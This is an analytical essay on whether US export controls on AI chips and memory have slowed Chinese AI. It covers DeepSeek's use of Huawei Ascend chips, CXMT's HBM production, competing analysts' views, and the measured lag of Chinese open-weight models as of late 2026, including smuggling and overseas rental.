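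But post-training is usually a small part of training. For V3, it took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours. Reasoning models need more post-training, but a successful post-training run still does not show that Ascends can handle pre-training, or which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4. Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training.

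Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also said in 2025 that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Neither source quotes DeepSeek on this.

DeepSeek may soon try again to train a model on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, that relied on industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the company would use the Ascend 950 as its core training hardware. Successful training would be far better evidence than any post-training run, but so far it is only a reported plan.

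### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

The best argument that the controls helped CXMT is that they gave it customers. Before December 2024, Huawei got most of the HBM for its Ascend chips from Samsung and had little need for CXMT's. Now Chinese chip designers are waiting for domestic HBM that costs more and performs worse than foreign HBM. Wang and colleagues believe these designers would still prefer foreign HBM if they could get it, which suggests that the controls created much of CXMT's market. Wang made a similar point about AI chips in August 2025, when he spoke to Fortune about a "market void" for Chinese competitors.

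The case has more support in software. Epoch AI argues that controls push Chinese developers onto Ascends, where they find faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. DeepSeek's Ascend libraries are an example. Shan and Patel describe an exchange between DeepSeek, which needs compute it can't buy, and Huawei, which needs a frontier lab to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

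The usual reply is that Beijing would have done this anyway. SemiAnalysis says that China's pursuit of self-sufficiency in chips "predates" the controls, and CXMT's history supports this. The city of Hefei helped found the company in 2016, six years before the October 2022 rules. According to Wang and colleagues, the city's investment funds paid for 80% of the first phase (14.4 billion of 18 billion yuan) and kept investing through almost a decade of losses.

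This shows that China wanted its own memory industry before the controls, but not that it would have built one as quickly without them. The timing of CXMT's HBM work doesn't show whether it would have, because CXMT could have been preparing for HBM controls. The company was reportedly making HBM2 before the December 2024 rules, and Reuters dates the start of its HBM3E work to as early as 2024, but by then the US already restricted AI chips and the press had discussed controls on HBM for months.

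The speed-up is most plausible in software, because Huawei and DeepSeek can write code for Ascends without any restricted tool. In HBM, the same policy that brings CXMT customers also makes it harder for CXMT to supply them. SemiAnalysis calculated that with enough HBM for all of China's advanced processor capacity, Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. This is an upper limit, because it assumes Huawei gets all of that capacity, but it is more than three times the number of Ascends that Epoch AI now expects.

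For at least the next few years, Huawei will probably lose more chips from being cut off from foreign HBM than it gains from the extra motive to develop HBM in China. Epoch AI also worked through an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, still less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

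## How other analysts read DeepSeek, and what has happened since

Wang starts from chips and memory and says little about the models trained on them. Most people who argued about export controls in early 2025 reasoned from DeepSeek's models back to the chips. Some also made predictions for 2026, which we can now compare with events.

### Late and leaky, but working

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was about as cheap to train as anyone following the field should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind American models that were roughly a year older. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as those models. Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million, and Amodei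 says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's".

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei's guess needs an outside check. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND wrote that every eight months better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, and that hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. Together these trends cut costs by a factor of four each year, which matches Amodei's figure.

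Amodei also thought DeepSeek had plenty of chips. He repeated a SemiAnalysis estimate that it had about 50,000 chips from the H100's generation, 24 times as many as it used to train V3. He guessed that the big American labs had only two or three times as many as DeepSeek. If so, V3 shows what a good team could do before the controls had made it very short of chips.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts more blame on the US government. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he reports that officials knew by December 2022 that Nvidia's A800 and H800 had made the first rule ineffective, but didn't fix it until October 2023. According to reporting he cites, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling in the meantime because the legal chips were good enough.

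Allen still supports the controls but expects less from them than Amodei did. He thinks they can slow China but not stop it, and that even extremely aggressive controls would give the United States a lead of at most a year or two. Amodei thought that if China could not get millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Wang agrees with this group that Chinese developers need Nvidia's chips and that stockpiles delay the effect of controls. He isn't known to have estimated the American lead in models, so he can't be placed between Allen and Amodei.

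### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

John Villasenor made the opposite case in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argued that a lab that can always buy more chips has little reason to use them well, while Chinese engineers had to find better methods. In his view, when China eventually makes its own leading chips, they will have both those chips and the better methods. Lizzi Lee, in *DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions*, also warned that the controls "risk accelerating Chinese innovation".

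There is good evidence that the controls affected what DeepSeek worked on. Many of V3's methods suit the H800's slow links. In CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model*, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller say limited compute probably prompted some of the company's innovations. Allen accepts this too.

But Villasenor also suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI as a whole, which implies that China would have moved more slowly with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently doesn't think so. He said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen adds that DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. And if V3's cost was on trend, there was no unusual jump in efficiency for a chip shortage to explain.

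RAND's reply to Villasenor's argument is weaker. Lin and Heim say that if less compute led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field. But small start-ups are usually short of money and staff as well. DeepSeek had a rich parent company and access to 10,000 A100s bought before the controls, so a moderate shortage of compute could have helped it.

Wang has not taken a position on this. His "market void" remark was about Chinese chipmakers' sales, which is a different way for controls to backfire.

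### Chris Miller's separate verdicts

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, concluded that the controls had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking but had "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models. He found only one announced foreign deal for Huawei's AI chips, for 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

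Miller is unusually specific about what would have happened without controls. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With state money, it would likely have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Miller also thinks better tools would have helped CXMT make HBM. Wang comes closest to Miller here, since he too expects the tool controls to limit CXMT. Wang estimates that CXMT is four years behind, but that estimate does not show how far behind it would be if it could buy any tool it wanted.

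Allen thinks China might already have been ahead in AI models without the controls, because its leading companies had been spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones. He also points out that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so each chip sold to China would have left one fewer for other customers, most of them American. This is a good argument for as long as the shortage lasts, however Chinese engineers respond.

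Some of Miller's evidence is out of date. He cited an official estimate that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. China can evidently sell its models in countries where it sells few AI chips.

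Miller answered "not really," but he did not argue for lifting the controls. He thought they might be limiting how many people Chinese companies could serve, since DeepSeek had to restrict access after R1's release. When President Trump allowed H200 sales, Miller (2025) warned in *Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard* that giving China advanced chips endangered US national security and the American AI industry.

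### Does efficiency make chips matter less?

Villasenor thought DeepSeek had undermined the assumption that advanced AI requires enormous amounts of compute. Amodei, Allen and RAND's writers replied that labs spend any savings on better models, so each chip becomes more valuable.

Suppose one lab has seven times as many chips as another, and both learn a method that halves the compute a task needs. The smaller lab can build a given model with half the chips, but it still has a seventh of its rival's computing power. Efficiency gains like this make the controls less effective if the US government wants to keep a particular ability out of China, but they change little if it wants American labs to stay ahead, as long as both sides have the method. DeepSeek published most of its methods, so American labs can use those too.

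Some abilities, such as hacking, can be dangerous even in a model that is less capable than the best ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Demand for chips has so far grown, as Amodei and Allen expected. After R1, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced data centre spending for 2025 that was nearly 50% above the previous year's record. Wang also describes growing demand in China, but he attributes it to reasoning models and doesn't discuss cheaper training.

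### The gap in late 2026

Supporters of the controls said early on that the policy needed time to work. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published in early 2025, reported that BIS officials expected the effect to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 generation. Rhodium expected Blackwell to dominate outside China by 2026. So if the controls were going to hold back Chinese models, the gap with US models should have started to widen by now.

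In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368.

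Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an estimate that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they can complete, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index.

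| Measure | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | DeepSeek R1, at release in January 2025 | 130 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3, at release in mid-2026 | 95 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Open-weight models generally, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

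Raschka's lags for Chinese models got shorter between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The models also seem to have become more useful in practice. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue. Wang is not listed as an author.

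This counts against the prediction that the controls would hold back Chinese models by 2026. Defenders of the prediction can't point to old stockpiles for much longer either, because the H800s sold in 2023 that explain how DeepSeek trained V3 are a poor explanation for a model released in November 2026.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. They leave out closed Chinese models and any American models that labs have not released. Chips also explain only part of the gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, even though Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford.

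### How a short lag can hide a large shortage

A lag can be only a few months even when the difference in compute is very large. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry.

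We can convert that ratio into time using growth rates from Epoch AI that Allen quotes. Compute grows about 4.6-fold a year and better algorithms add another factor of three, so labs' effective compute grows about 13.8-fold a year. If both countries' labs grow at that rate, a lab with a seventh of its rival's compute will reach the rival's present level in about nine months. By the same calculation, Raschka's 93 days corresponds to having about half the leader's compute, and a lag of six or seven months corresponds to having about a quarter.

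The calculation is crude because the growth rates date from early 2025 and a country's total compute doesn't show how much one lab uses for training. But it suggests that the best Chinese labs are closer to the frontier than China's share of the world's chips would predict. Good engineering could explain part of the difference. So could smuggled chips, rented chips and copying from American models, and each of these makes the gap a worse test of whether the controls work.

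**Smuggling.** *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 chips. The byline names only three of the eight writers, so it doesn't show whether Wang contributed.

The article's public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so the gap suggests that servers reached China through other countries. This trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the average price on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes was $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for most ordinary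 servers. The article puts the value visible in these statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

Amodei had written that China could hide $1 billion of such trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. He seems to have been too optimistic, although this may be partly because enforcement was weak. Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says the US government could reduce smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will. Sanders also thinks the controls still work despite the smuggling because they make China's AI development much more expensive.

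**Rented compute.** Alvin Graylin, an observer at the Shanghai conference, calls China's shortage of compute "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Practitioners there told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time. He reports that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners abroad. So the labs managed the shortage partly by using American chips in other countries, a practice BIS moved to restrict only in November 2026.

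In the same report, Paul Triolo mentions an allegation that Moonshot used Blackwells in Southeast Asia. Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model in Raschka's 93-day gap. If the allegation is true, the company with the smallest measured gap had found a way around the controls, so we can learn little from that gap about what a Chinese lab could do without restricted chips.

A lab can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, which gives it some of the benefit of the other lab's compute without paying for it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Allen finds the evidence "quite strong" because the output of early DeepSeek models often identified them as ChatGPT. That seems too confident, since the models could have learned this from the large amount of ChatGPT text already on the web.

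A lab that relies on distillation has to wait until it can use the better model, so it will tend to stay a few months behind. That would produce lags much like those in the table, but so would working out the same methods independently a few months later, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

Wang's known statements do not estimate how much smuggling, overseas rental or distillation has helped Chinese labs.

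### Would tighter controls still help?

If Chinese labs owe their position mostly to American chips and models, stricter enforcement could set them back. Graylin doubts that it would achieve much now. He accepts that the controls hurt Chinese companies, but thinks the companies have adapted so thoroughly that further tightening would have less effect.

Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds reach a different result in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026. They estimate that strictly enforcing against smuggling and remote access and ending H200 licences would raise America's 2027 compute advantage from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030, the advantage would be seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly.

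On the growth rates used above, going from sixfold to twelvefold would add only about three months to China's lag. The value of three months depends on how soon far more powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites an argument by Sullivan and Tal Feldman that the United States should tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly. If progress is about to level off, a few months matter much less and the lost sales matter more. Amodei expects powerful AI soon and wants strict controls. Wang has not said publicly which he expects.
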